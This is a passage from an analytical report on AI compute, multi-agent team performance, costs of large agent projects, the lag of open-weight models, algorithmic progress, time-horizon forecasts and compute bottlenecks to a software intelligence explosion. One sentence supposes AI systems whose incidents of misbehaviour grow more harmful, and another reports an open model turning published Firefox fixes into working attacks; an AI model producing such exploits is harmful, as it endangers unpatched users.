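| Office tasks | 63% | 66% | 56% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Software repair | 52% | 51% | 44% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | 35% | 17% |

Every type of team did much better than a single agent at financial analysis and much worse at planning. Across all tasks and team types, the average relative change was −0.3%. Small differences in the software and command-line rows mean little, because each combination of model and team attempted only 20 tasks there.

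Kim and colleagues looked at records of the runs to explain the two extremes. When a team analysed a company, one agent could read regulatory news, another the company's official filings and a third the reports on its operations. A single agent had to explore these one after another and covered less. In Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe for an object, moved the materials and crafted it. A centralised team assigned one agent to the recipe and another to an inventory that all of them could already see, so only the third agent's work was necessary.

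Discussion between agents also used up a small token budget. A single agent took about 7 turns per task, a centralised team 28 and a hybrid team 44. The average budget was 4,800 tokens, or about 670 per turn for the single agent and 110 for the hybrid team. Kim and colleagues estimate that the number of turns grows with team size to the power 1.7, so doubling the team more than triples the number of turns. In a separate test with up to nine agents, teams of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents, and teams of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer.

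Kim and colleagues conclude that extra agents tend to hurt performance once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. Two results weaken the evidence for this threshold. Decentralised teams did better than single agents on office tasks, where single agents already scored 63%. And the link between a high single-agent score and a loss from extra agents was no longer statistically significant once Kim and colleagues accounted for all 260 of their results coming from only six benchmarks.

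The size of the budget may matter more than the threshold. AISI's agents had between 2.5 million and 100 million tokens per attempt, at least hundreds of times as many as these teams had. With that many tokens, a team can send long messages and still leave each member enough for serious work. The trials are good evidence that dividing up a sequential task wastes a small budget, but much weaker evidence about projects that cost thousands of dollars.

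### Large projects and what they cost

One of the best-documented projects of that size is a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a processor can run. In February 2026 the Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini described how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6, working in parallel, had written one for the programming language C in about two weeks. The work took nearly 2,000 sessions and cost just under $20,000, and the agents read 2 billion tokens and wrote 140 million. The finished compiler had 100,000 lines of code and could compile the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system.

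The agents had no leader. Each claimed a task by writing a note in a shared folder. This worked well while hundreds of separate tests were failing, because each agent could take a different one. But compiling Linux was a single large task. All the agents ran into the same fault, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes, so 16 agents were no better than one. In Amdahl's terms, Carlini turned this sequential work into parallel work. He had GCC, an established compiler, compile most of the Linux files and left a random selection to the new compiler, so that each agent could look for faults in different files.

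The $20,000 doesn't include Carlini's own labour on the tests and working environment, or the decades of work behind GCC and the public test suites. The finished compiler still relied on GCC for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, and the programs it produced ran more slowly than those GCC produces with all optimisation switched off. According to Carlini, the earlier Opus 4.5 could build a compiler that passed large test suites, but not one that could compile any large real project. A better model apparently made the difference, and it is unclear whether more copies of the old one could have done the same.

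In September 2026, Anthropic said that a larger group of about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists use to edit genes. If all the agents ran throughout, they worked for almost 20,000 hours in total, which would take one agent more than two years running continuously. Searching databases suits a large group because agents can examine different sequences without waiting for each other. The new system's function was still unknown in early October.

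How much people guided the search is in dispute. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that the discovery was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic told The New York Times that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not access them. The answer affects how much of the discovery can be credited to the 20,000 agent-hours. A hint that rules out 99% of the places to look helps as much as using a hundred times as many agents, but the count of agents and hours doesn't include it.

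Figures for a whole company are less prone to this problem because they cover routine work as well as the best results. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) puts the median researcher's AI use at $2,400 a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. The heaviest users spent up to $23,000 a day, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (Udinmwen, 2026). When researchers gave agents tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed an estimated 46% without help in October, up from 23% in March. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models.

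With spending this high, a shortage of tokens is unlikely to be the main reason for the 25%. The rise since March is hard to attribute because both the models and the spending changed. Researchers may also give agents harder tasks as the agents improve, in which case the success rate would understate the progress. List prices probably exceed what it costs OpenAI to run its own models.

Very little is known publicly about the cost of the mathematical proofs of 2026. The session in which Claude found the faster 3SUM algorithm produced 16 million output tokens. At an illustrative price of $100 per million tokens, that output would cost $1,600. This excludes input tokens and any other sessions in which Claude worked on open problems and found nothing. No comparable figure seems to be public for OpenAI's disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May or its proof of the Unique Games Conjecture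 in October. These results show that AI systems can solve such problems, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether a solution took a thousand dollars of compute or many millions.

### Published successes and average returns

Companies usually publish the projects that worked. OpenAI described its collection of scientific case studies with GPT-5 as curated illustrations and "not a systematic sample". Such reports can show what is possible at a given price, but a buyer also needs to know about the failures to estimate what another $20,000 will achieve. Suppose a company spends $10,000 on each of 200 open problems, solves two and publishes only those two. Each solution would appear to have cost $10,000, but the company spent $2 million in total, or $1 million per solution.

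METR (2026) has proposed a measure that avoids this problem, the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which an agent achieves the same improvement as people would. On smaller budgets the agent achieves more than people would, and on larger ones it achieves less. METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible. It calculated that people need about $2,500 of labour for each 1% improvement, based on interviews with two prolific contributors and an AI model's estimates of the work behind recent entries. It then ran agents on a version of the program that trained the model in under 86 seconds.

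After more than $10,000 of spending, the horizons ranged from zero to about $3,000. The agent with the highest horizon matched people up to an improvement of roughly 1.2% and then fell behind. The two oldest models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, seemed to make progress, but it disappeared when METR remeasured their final programs. Training times vary by chance, so an agent that tries many versions and keeps the fastest will often keep a lucky one. A large group of agents that reports only its best measurement has the same problem, which gets worse as the group grows.

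Even if an agent is a better buy than a person for the first $3,000, running it again may add little. METR explains why with a model of apple picking. An agent that can reach only the low branches picks quickly at first, but a second agent of the same kind finds those branches bare. Newer models may be able to find harder improvements, and improvements are hard to find in a program that people have already optimised for years. More agents would also have needed more processors to test their ideas, since experiments, not tokens, accounted for 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs.

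## Comparisons across released models and developers

Developers rarely publish how much compute they used to train their best models, so researchers estimate it from parameter counts, training data or hardware. The table lists some of Epoch AI's estimates alongside each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 |
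| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 142 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ (speculative) | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ (speculative) | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 |

Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, used about a quarter of GPT-4's compute and scored 22 points higher. Grok 4, from xAI, used perhaps 86 times as much compute as Kimi K2.5 and scored about the same. Six models are too few to show a trend, and two of the estimates are little better than guesses, but compute alone does not predict these scores.

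### What compute figures leave out

Because compute and methods have improved together, the same trend in scores is consistent with very different estimates of compute's effect. Ho and colleagues found that the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year on the index's original scale, where GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. Training compute for notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year. If compute caused all of the improvement, each tenfold increase in compute added 0.90 units. If better methods also made each FLOP 2.8 times as productive every year, a common estimate, each tenfold increase in compute added 0.52 units.

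*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) describes the index as rising linearly with the logarithm of compute. Ho and colleagues did not use compute to build the index, so the link is not an artefact of its construction. But a straight line would appear in either of the two cases above, and only the slope due to compute would differ. Separating the two cases requires models that break the pattern, such as small models released late, and those are often unusual in other ways.

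Data quality is one of those ways. In 2023 Microsoft trained phi-1, a programming model with 1.3 billion parameters, on a small dataset that combined carefully filtered code with textbook material written for the purpose by OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Phi-1 solved 51% of a standard set of programming problems, compared with 34% for StarCoder, an open model trained with more than 200 times the compute. The comparison leaves out the compute that went into GPT-3.5.

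Training a model on the output of a stronger one is called distillation. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek tried two ways of improving the same 32-billion-parameter base model. A copy trained on output from DeepSeek's much larger R1 model solved 73% of the problems in a mathematics competition, while a copy trained by reinforcement learning (RL) alone solved 47%. A regression on pretraining compute would predict the same score for both copies.

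Most closed models have no public compute figure, and the available figures may omit RL or synthetic data generation. Even random errors in the compute estimates make the relation between compute and scores look weaker than it is.

### The best score at a given amount of compute

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, avoided some of these problems by looking at how well the best models do at each level of compute, instead of the average model. They collected results for about 5,000 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and tested another 2,400 themselves. The models date from 2022 to March 2026. Most are further-trained versions of a base model, and for these they counted only the base model's pretraining compute.

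For each of six benchmarks, they fitted the curve

q(z) = y₀ + L σ(a + bz),

where z is the base-10 logarithm of compute, σ is the S-shaped logistic function, y₀ is the lowest score and y₀ + L the highest. They chose the curve so that about 98% of models at any level of compute would score below it. The fitting method does this by penalising the curve 49 times as heavily for lying a point below a model's score as for lying a point above it.

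They did not simply use the highest score, because it depends on how many people tried and whether any of them cheated. One version of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, with "Benchmaxx" in its name, scored 83% on a reasoning benchmark, while the next best version scored 36%.

At 10²⁴ FLOP, the curves give 83% for following instructions, 70% for the reasoning benchmark, 54% for hard competition mathematics and 42% for graduate-level science questions. Zhang and colleagues then fitted the curves to models from one period and tested them on models from the next three months. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models above the curve was within 2 percentage points of the intended 2%.

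This is less impressive than it sounds, because a flat line that ignored compute came within 3.6 points on average across the six benchmarks, against 2.2 for the S-curve. On a measure that also counts how far the scores lie from each line, the S-curve's error was about a fifth lower than the flat line's. The sample also contains fewer independent levels of compute than its size suggests, since more than 600 of the models were versions of one base model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. The 2,400 extra models provide better support. Some were released a year after the data used for the curves, yet the old curves still lay above nearly all of the extra models' scores, except in mathematics.

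The best mathematics scores kept rising at the same pretraining compute. For models with 13 billion parameters, Zhang and colleagues estimate that the attainable score rose from 3% for the earliest models in their data to 94% for the latest. On MMLU-Pro, an exam-style benchmark that depends more on knowledge, the score rose from 15% to 52%, and larger models kept a clear advantage. Reinforcement learning and distillation probably explain much of the difference between mathematics and MMLU-Pro, since both work well on problems with checkable answers and neither counts as pretraining compute.

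Models with the same number of parameters can still differ in training compute, however. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, recent open models use about 20 times as much data per parameter as Chinchilla's rule prescribes, so they take about 20 times the training compute of a same-size model that follows the rule. When models are compared by compute, the best mathematics scores rose mainly among those with the most compute, with little sign of general improvement among the rest.

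### How much comes from better methods

In 2024, before the study behind the ECI, Anson Ho and colleagues compared several hundred language models and estimated that better methods had cut the compute needed for a given performance about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Parker Whitfill argued in 2025 that the true figure may be about a tenth of that, because models with more compute also tended to use it more efficiently, and the study had not fully separated the effect of more compute from that of more efficient use.

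Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They removed one improvement at a time from small modern models and measured how much more compute the models then needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements saved less than half the compute, and all of them together gave less than a 10-fold gain. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that known improvements they could not test add less than another factor of 10, which would put the total gain for small models below 100-fold.

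Multiplying the estimated gains from each improvement gives 21.7, but a model with all the improvements was only 7.9 times as efficient as the old baseline.

Most of the missing gain seems to come from changes that help more as compute grows. The main one is the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, which began replacing an older design, the LSTM, in 2017. Gundlach and colleagues' LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as their transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. By contrast, a transformer with most of the post-2017 improvements removed fell behind a modern one by about the same factor at every scale.

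For example, suppose the reducible loss falls as C^(−0.15) with an old method and as C^(−0.20) with a new one, starting from the same value. The new method can match the old one's result at compute C using only C^0.75, so the gain in efficiency is C^0.25. Each 10,000-fold increase in compute makes this gain 10 times larger. If developers increase compute 4.1-fold a year and nobody invents anything, measured progress is still about 42% a year relative to the old method, but zero relative to the new one.

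Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to the compute used in 2023 and account for a 3,360-fold gain over the LSTM. The transformer and the change from Kaplan's to Chinchilla's balance of size and data make up 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. They extrapolate very far, since their largest model had only 29 million parameters. Their direct finding that small models gained less than 100-fold is more secure. If it holds generally, developers with little compute get much less from the same published methods than developers with a lot.

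### How far behind the leaders

One measure of what less-resourced developers achieve is how long they take to match the leaders. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes the score of each major open-weight model and counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached it. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, up from 64 when Moonshot released the weights a month earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind.

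Amazon is far richer than Moonshot, so open-weight developers are not always poor. Raschka adds that closed developers may have reached these scores earlier with private models. If so, developers differ more in what they can build than their released models show.

How far open models lag behind the leaders also depends on the test. Epoch AI estimated an average lag of 3 months, or 7 ECI points, in October 2025 and 4 months, or 8 points, in May 2026. It found a lag of 6 to 7 months on hacking tasks in October 2026, and about 7 months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks on the forum LessWrong, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can train for a public benchmark, deliberately or not, which may make open models look closer to the leaders than they are.

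If compute grows 4.1-fold a year and methods improve 2.8-fold, the leaders' effective compute grows about 11-fold a year. A developer with equally good methods but a tenth of the leaders' compute would be roughly 11 months behind. Kimi K2.5's estimated compute was roughly a tenth of GPT-5's. The lag on private benchmarks is close to 11 months, but the lag on general indexes is less than half that. Distillation could explain part of the difference, as could knowing which of the leaders' ideas had worked.

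The differences in hardware are larger than the differences in scores. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimated the computing capacity of one of the largest AI data centres in China. They counted the rooftop cooling units in satellite images to estimate how much power the computers could use, and used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips the buildings held. They put the capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 processors, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000, or about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

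Only two other Chinese sites in their search seemed likely to match or slightly exceed it. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (2026), Somala and Bye estimate that Huawei produces about a twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia. Neither ratio directly measures the compute available to Chinese developers, since some also use Nvidia chips, including chips they rent abroad. The leading developers also use much of their compute to serve customers and run experiments, so a rival with much less total compute can match one of their training runs.

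Competition gives buyers similar performance at lower prices. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) lists an open model that scores two points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on a general index and costs 30% as much. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the performance of the leading models within a year. Prices are an imperfect guide to compute because they include profit margins, but a model that runs on one consumer card does need less hardware. This fits Ruiloba Portilla's estimate that the cost of reaching a fixed score fell rapidly.

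Cheap access to a model can matter more than how far it still trails the leading models. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates. Each attack cost about $1,000.

### When the gap closes and when it grows

On some benchmarks, rich and poor developers look equal because their models all score close to the maximum. The research firm SemiAnalysis combined four benchmarks from the GPT-3.5 period into a score out of 100. Meta's open Llama 2 was 36 points behind GPT-3.5 Turbo. By December 2024, DeepSeek's open V3 model was 1.4 points behind OpenAI's GPT-4o, at 94.1 against 95.5, and even a perfect score would have been only 5.9 points ahead of V3.

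Fogelson and colleagues worked out which measures must behave this way in the long run. They imagine two developers who start with the same effective compute, C₀. The poor developer always spends the same amount, but better chips and methods multiply its effective compute by a every year. The rich developer benefits from the same improvements and also spends more each year, so its effective compute grows by a larger factor, b. After t years, the gap on a performance measure P is

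P(bᵗC₀) − P(aᵗC₀).

P can be any smooth measure that never falls as compute rises. Fogelson and colleagues call P "meek" if the gap shrinks to zero for every C₀ and every b > a > 1, and "mighty" otherwise.

Every measure with a maximum is meek because both developers' effective compute grows without limit. Both scores therefore approach the maximum, and the difference between them shrinks toward zero, even if the rich developer ends up with a billion times as much compute.

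For a measure with no maximum, the dividing line is log log C, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. The logarithms of the two developers' compute are t log b + log C₀ and t log a + log C₀. Their difference keeps growing, but their ratio approaches log b / log a. Taking the logarithm again turns that ratio into a difference, so the gap in log log C approaches the constant log(log b / log a). Fogelson and colleagues prove that the gap in P closes exactly when P(C)/log log C approaches zero, provided the slope of P against log log C eventually only rises or only falls.

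| Growth with effective compute C | Example | Gap in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Levels off at a maximum | Benchmark score | Closes |
| Square root of log log C | None known | Closes |
| log log C | None known | Constant |
| log C | ECI, if the straight line continues | Grows steadily |
| Power of C | Time horizon, if the trend continues | Grows exponentially |

Log log C grows so slowly that squaring the compute, for instance from 10²⁴ to 10⁴⁸ FLOP, adds only 0.69 to it (using natural logarithms). Most measures in use are either bounded or grow much faster than this, so in practice the main question is whether a measure has a maximum. Fogelson and colleagues also show that the classification stays the same if compute grows as a power of time instead of exponentially.

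A richer developer's advantage can keep growing on one measure of an ability but not on another. A cheap smartphone can beat any human chess player, so a richer developer gains almost nothing in games against people, but its advantage in games between programs keeps growing. Suppose the odds of winning always equal the ratio of compute, as they roughly did in Jones's Hex experiments. If two developers start with equal compute and one triples its compute relative to the other every year, it wins 75% of games after one year and 96% after three.

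Harm from AI errors likewise depends on both how often they happen and how severe they are. If each year an AI system misbehaves half as often, but its greater abilities make each incident three times as harmful, the expected harm grows by 50% a year even as the error rate approaches zero.

### From errors per step to task length

The time horizon and the success rate are another such pair. Suppose a task has n steps, each step fails independently with chance e, and a single failure ruins the task. The chance of success is (1 − e)ⁿ. Setting this to one half gives the 50% horizon,

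n = ln 0.5 / ln(1 − e) ≈ 0.69/e.

The horizon is 69 steps at an error rate of 1%, 138 steps at 0.5%, and 693 steps at 0.1%. Cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.5% raises success on each step only from 99% to 99.5%, but it doubles the length of task that the system can complete. This change is much more noticeable to a user who wants to hand over a whole project than to one who checks every step.

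Fogelson and colleagues illustrate the contrast with a projection that starts from GPT-4. The rich developer's time horizon doubles every 7 months. The poor developer follows the same path at 55% of the speed, because its effective compute grows about 3.8-fold a year, compared with about 11.4-fold for the rich developer. The researchers' formulas give the following values.

| Years after start | Horizon, rich | Horizon, poor | Success on 1-hour tasks, rich | Success on 1-hour tasks, poor |
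|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 minutes | 6 minutes | 12% | 12% |
| 4 | 11 hours | 1.3 hours | 89% | 56% |
| 8 | 1,300 hours | 18 hours | 99.8% | 92% |
| 12 | 154,000 hours | 250 hours | over 99.9% | 99% |

The gap in success on one-hour tasks widens to about 33 percentage points and then almost disappears, while the gap in horizons keeps growing throughout. Fogelson and colleagues present the projection as an illustration rather than a forecast, and the 154,000 hours is not a literal estimate. The projection does show that a gap that must eventually close can stay large for many years.

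If each step of a task had the same, independent chance of failure, the 50% horizon would be 3.1 times as long as the 80% horizon, but METR reports a ratio of about 5. On tasks four times as long as the 50% horizon, this simple model predicts 6% success, while METR's curve gives about 23%. Success rates fall more gradually with task length than the model predicts, probably because some long tasks are easy and some short ones are hard.

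Real agents can also notice and correct their mistakes. If an agent with a 1% error rate repairs nine out of ten errors, its effective error rate falls to 0.1% and its horizon rises from 69 to 693 steps, although it is no more accurate on the first try. But Akshit Sinha and colleagues, who derived the formula for the horizon, found that models were more likely to make an error when their earlier errors were still in the text they were reading.

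The link from compute to errors is weaker still. Fogelson and colleagues argue that halving the error rate requires halving the reducible loss, which takes about 90 times the compute by Hoffmann's formula. With effective compute growing 11.4-fold a year, the horizon would double only every 22 months, about a third as fast as they project. RL, better tools and error correction must account for much of the horizon's actual growth, and none of them has to follow the law for pretraining loss.

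A small share of unavoidable failures would change the conclusion. Suppose one step in 500 needs information or permission that the agent cannot get. Its error rate can't fall below 0.2%, so its horizon can't exceed about 346 steps however much compute its developer has. Fogelson and colleagues' theorem implies that the gap between rich and poor developers closes when the horizon has a maximum like this. The share of such steps in long tasks has to be measured, and it probably differs between fields. A mathematical proof needs no outside information or permission, whereas a business project may depend on other people at every stage.

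### Whether poorer developers share in progress

The theorem assumes that the poor developer's effective compute keeps growing. If better chips and methods never reached that developer, a would equal 1 and its score would not change, so the gap would remain even on a bounded test. Slower sharing only delays convergence. Fogelson and colleagues conclude that methods that help more at larger scale also only delay it, because they act like extra growth in the rich developer's compute. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer is one such method.

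Secrecy could slow sharing considerably. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers may pull ahead by using RL directly on feedback from their users. A developer with few users can't copy this by reading a paper. Distillation helps narrow the gap by giving poorer developers some of the benefit of compute that richer ones paid for.

The rich developer's spending may not keep growing exponentially either. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing 4-fold a year and OpenAI's 3-fold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Spending can grow at that rate only if revenue or investment keeps pace. If spending growth slows, the gap in compute itself may start to shrink.

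The theorem's picture of a poor developer does not fit the open-weight record well. A developer with a constant budget takes t years to reach the level that the leader reached in 0.55t years, so its lag should grow by more than five months every year. Starting from GPT-4's release, the lag would have reached about 20 months by December 2026. Raschka measured a lag of three months for the best open model and lags of about two to six months for earlier leading open models, with no steady increase. Companies such as Moonshot have evidently increased their own spending, learned from the leaders, or both, but how much each contributed cannot be determined from the release dates.

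## Forecasting capability from compute

Forecasters want to know how fast the leading developers will advance, and how much they would slow down if their compute grew more slowly. Both METR's time horizons and developers' compute had grown exponentially since 2019, but any two exponential trends look proportional on a chart, whether or not one causes the other. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) therefore built a model that assumes compute growth causes time horizons to grow, and worked out the implications of that assumption.

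### From compute to time horizons

The model has two equations. In the first, the time horizon Y depends only on effective compute:

Y = F(AC).

C is training compute, A is the multiplier from better algorithms, and F can be any smooth function. The second equation describes how algorithms improve, in a form that economists use for research in general:

dA/dt = k A^(1−β) E^λ.

E is research compute, and k, λ and β are positive constants. A higher λ means extra experiments help more, and a higher β means new ideas get harder to find more quickly. The model assumes that compute for experiments is the only scarce input, so the equation has no term for researchers.

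Dividing by A gives the growth rate of algorithms, k E^λ / A^β. If research compute grows steadily, this rate settles at the level where E^λ and A^β grow equally fast. Below that level E^λ pulls ahead and progress speeds up, and above it progress slows down. Writing g for the growth rate of a quantity's logarithm, the settled rate is

g_A = (λ/β) g_E.

At recent rates of compute growth, half of this adjustment takes only months.

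The horizon then grows at the rate γ(g_C + g_A), where γ is the percentage rise in the horizon from 1% more effective compute. If training compute and research compute both grow at the rate g, this becomes

g_Y = γ(1 + λ/β) g.

Horizons and compute both grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025, so γ must have been constant too, which makes F a power law. As long as γ stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon.

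Suppose λ equals β, γ is 0.454 and compute grows 4-fold a year. Algorithms then also improve 4-fold, effective compute grows 16-fold, and the horizon doubles every 6.6 months, close to the seven months METR first reported. If compute grows only 2-fold a year, which is half the rate on a logarithmic scale, the horizon doubles every 13.2 months.

### The test on Llama and Qwen

In this model, better algorithms act like extra compute. Models built with the same algorithms should therefore form a straight line on a chart of log horizon against log training compute, and the lines for different families should have the same slope. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, each of which comes in several sizes that the developer trained in much the same way. They mostly estimated the horizons from benchmark scores, but they also ran the Llama models on METR's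 tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does.

Whitfill and colleagues fitted a single slope to 30 data points, with a separate intercept for each combination of family and benchmark. Across about four orders of magnitude of compute, the shared slope explained 90.6% of the variation left after accounting for the intercepts (R² = 0.906). The largest models fell below the line, possibly because all the Llama models were trained on the same amount of text, so larger models had less data relative to their size. Adjusting for this with Hoffmann's formula raised R² to 0.949 and gave a γ of about 0.454, which means that ten times the training compute gives a horizon 2.8 times as long.

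The fit supports the first equation over the range tested, although a curve that flattens at the top fitted slightly better (R² = 0.972). The fit doesn't test the second equation, because neither family shows how research compute leads to better algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues also used γ to estimate that algorithms improve 3.5-fold a year, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.9-fold to 37-fold.

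One forecast uses OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute follows its past trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly. With this slowdown, the forecast is that AI will complete tasks that take a person one month, at 50% reliability, in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Later milestones are delayed more because more of the compute growth they require happens after the slowdown. If returns to compute are diminishing, as the flatter curve suggests, the delays are longer, and the delay for one-week tasks grows from two years to seven.

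### What happened in 2026

A year later, METR measured much faster growth. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models reached 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

If horizon growth is proportional to compute growth, shortening the horizon's doubling time from 7 months to 3.6 requires the logarithm of compute to grow 1.9 times as fast. Compute that used to grow 4-fold a year would have to grow about 15-fold a year. The table compares this with Epoch AI's estimates.

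| What the figure counts | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Training compute of notable models | about 4-fold |
| The world's AI computing capacity, January 2026 | 3.3-fold |
| Anthropic's spending on compute, November 2026 | 4-fold |
| OpenAI's spending on compute, November 2026 | 3-fold |
| Training and research compute needed to explain 3.6 months | about 15-fold |

None of the estimates exactly measures the model's input. The two spending figures are in dollars and include the cost of serving customers. But even if a dollar bought 40% more compute each year, Anthropic's compute would grow only 5.6-fold. A company could also shift compute from serving customers to research, but only until none is left to shift. Compute growth alone therefore does not explain the faster trend.

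Growth had sped up before Whitfill and colleagues published, so their assumption of a constant rate was doubtful even then. The seven-month doubling time is an average over 2019 to 2025. For models released since 2024, the doubling time on the original tasks was already 109 days, or 3.6 months, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026).

Changes to the tasks also affect estimates of AI time horizons. In January 2026 METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228, which shortened the estimated doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and estimated the times for the rest. By May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on this set.

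Part of the rapid growth before 2025 may also be due to the task-length scale. The best models went from under 4 minutes with GPT-4 to an hour with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, passing through the range up to 30 minutes that Fithian found unusually easy. The later growth, from 1 hour to 27 hours, was in a range where difficulty rises more steadily with task length.

Errors in the human completion times are a smaller worry for the trend. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026), the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler allowed for uncertain times and for people who failed the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A systematic error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, but a constant factor doesn't change how quickly horizons double. The trend could still be wrong if METR's more skilled testers worked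 on the harder tasks, and ErnestScribbler could not check whether they did.

RL probably explains much of the speed-up after 2024. By Ord's estimate, it started at around 1% of pretraining compute, so a developer could increase RL compute 100-fold while only doubling the total. A chart of total training compute would hardly show the increase. Epoch AI found faster progress on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where RL works well. Progress did not speed up in the same way on a fourth measure, WeirdML V2, on which models work without outside tools. If this explanation is right, horizons should grow more slowly once RL takes up a large share of training compute, unless developers find another source of improvement that needs little compute.

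### Whether research runs short of compute or labour

AI systems that do research could also speed up progress without extra compute. Whitfill and colleagues assume this won't happen and say their model stops applying if it does. In an appendix, they add human labour to the second equation. Halving compute growth then cuts horizon growth by 45% instead of 50%, because OpenAI's staff was growing only 1.6-fold a year. AI labour can grow much faster. With the appendix's values and compute growing 4-fold a year, research labour would have to grow about 45-fold a year to double the horizon's growth rate on its own.

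The appendix assumes that labour can make up for a shortage of compute at a fairly generous rate. A more general formula makes that rate adjustable. It is called the constant-elasticity, or CES, production function:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ).

Here Y is the speed of algorithmic progress, K is research compute, L is research labour by people and AI, α is the weight on compute, and ρ sets how easily one input can replace the other. If the weights are equal, K is fixed at 1 and ρ is −0.2, then as L grows without limit, L^ρ shrinks to zero and Y approaches 0.5^(−5) = 32. With compute fixed, more research labour could then raise the speed of progress to at most 32 times today's.

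The table gives the speed-up for other amounts of labour and other values of ρ.

| Research labour | ρ = 0 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = −0.4 | ρ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| 100 times | 10 | 6.0 | 3.9 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 times | 32 | 10 | 4.9 | 2.0 |
| Unlimited | no limit | 32 | 5.7 | 2 |

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) sets out the economists' case for a low ceiling on how much AI progress can speed up without more compute, then argues against it. A software intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI improves AI algorithms faster and faster without extra hardware. Sceptics argue that researchers need compute to run the experiments that show what works. Once researchers waste no compute, adding more of them helps little, and progress slows as ideas get harder to find. Economic estimates of ρ, which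 measures how easily research labour can replace compute, run from about −1.2 to −0.15, implying a maximum speed-up of roughly 2 to 100 times. Epoch AI had used an estimate from American manufacturing that corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4, and concluded that such an explosion would end before efficiency had improved tenfold.

In the Forethought note, Tom Davidson gives several reasons to expect a higher ρ in AI research. The economic estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, while an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. Over longer periods, firms reorganise to use whichever input is plentiful, and estimates of ρ rise towards zero. The estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, but not of making them more skilled. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be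 six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best one at their company.

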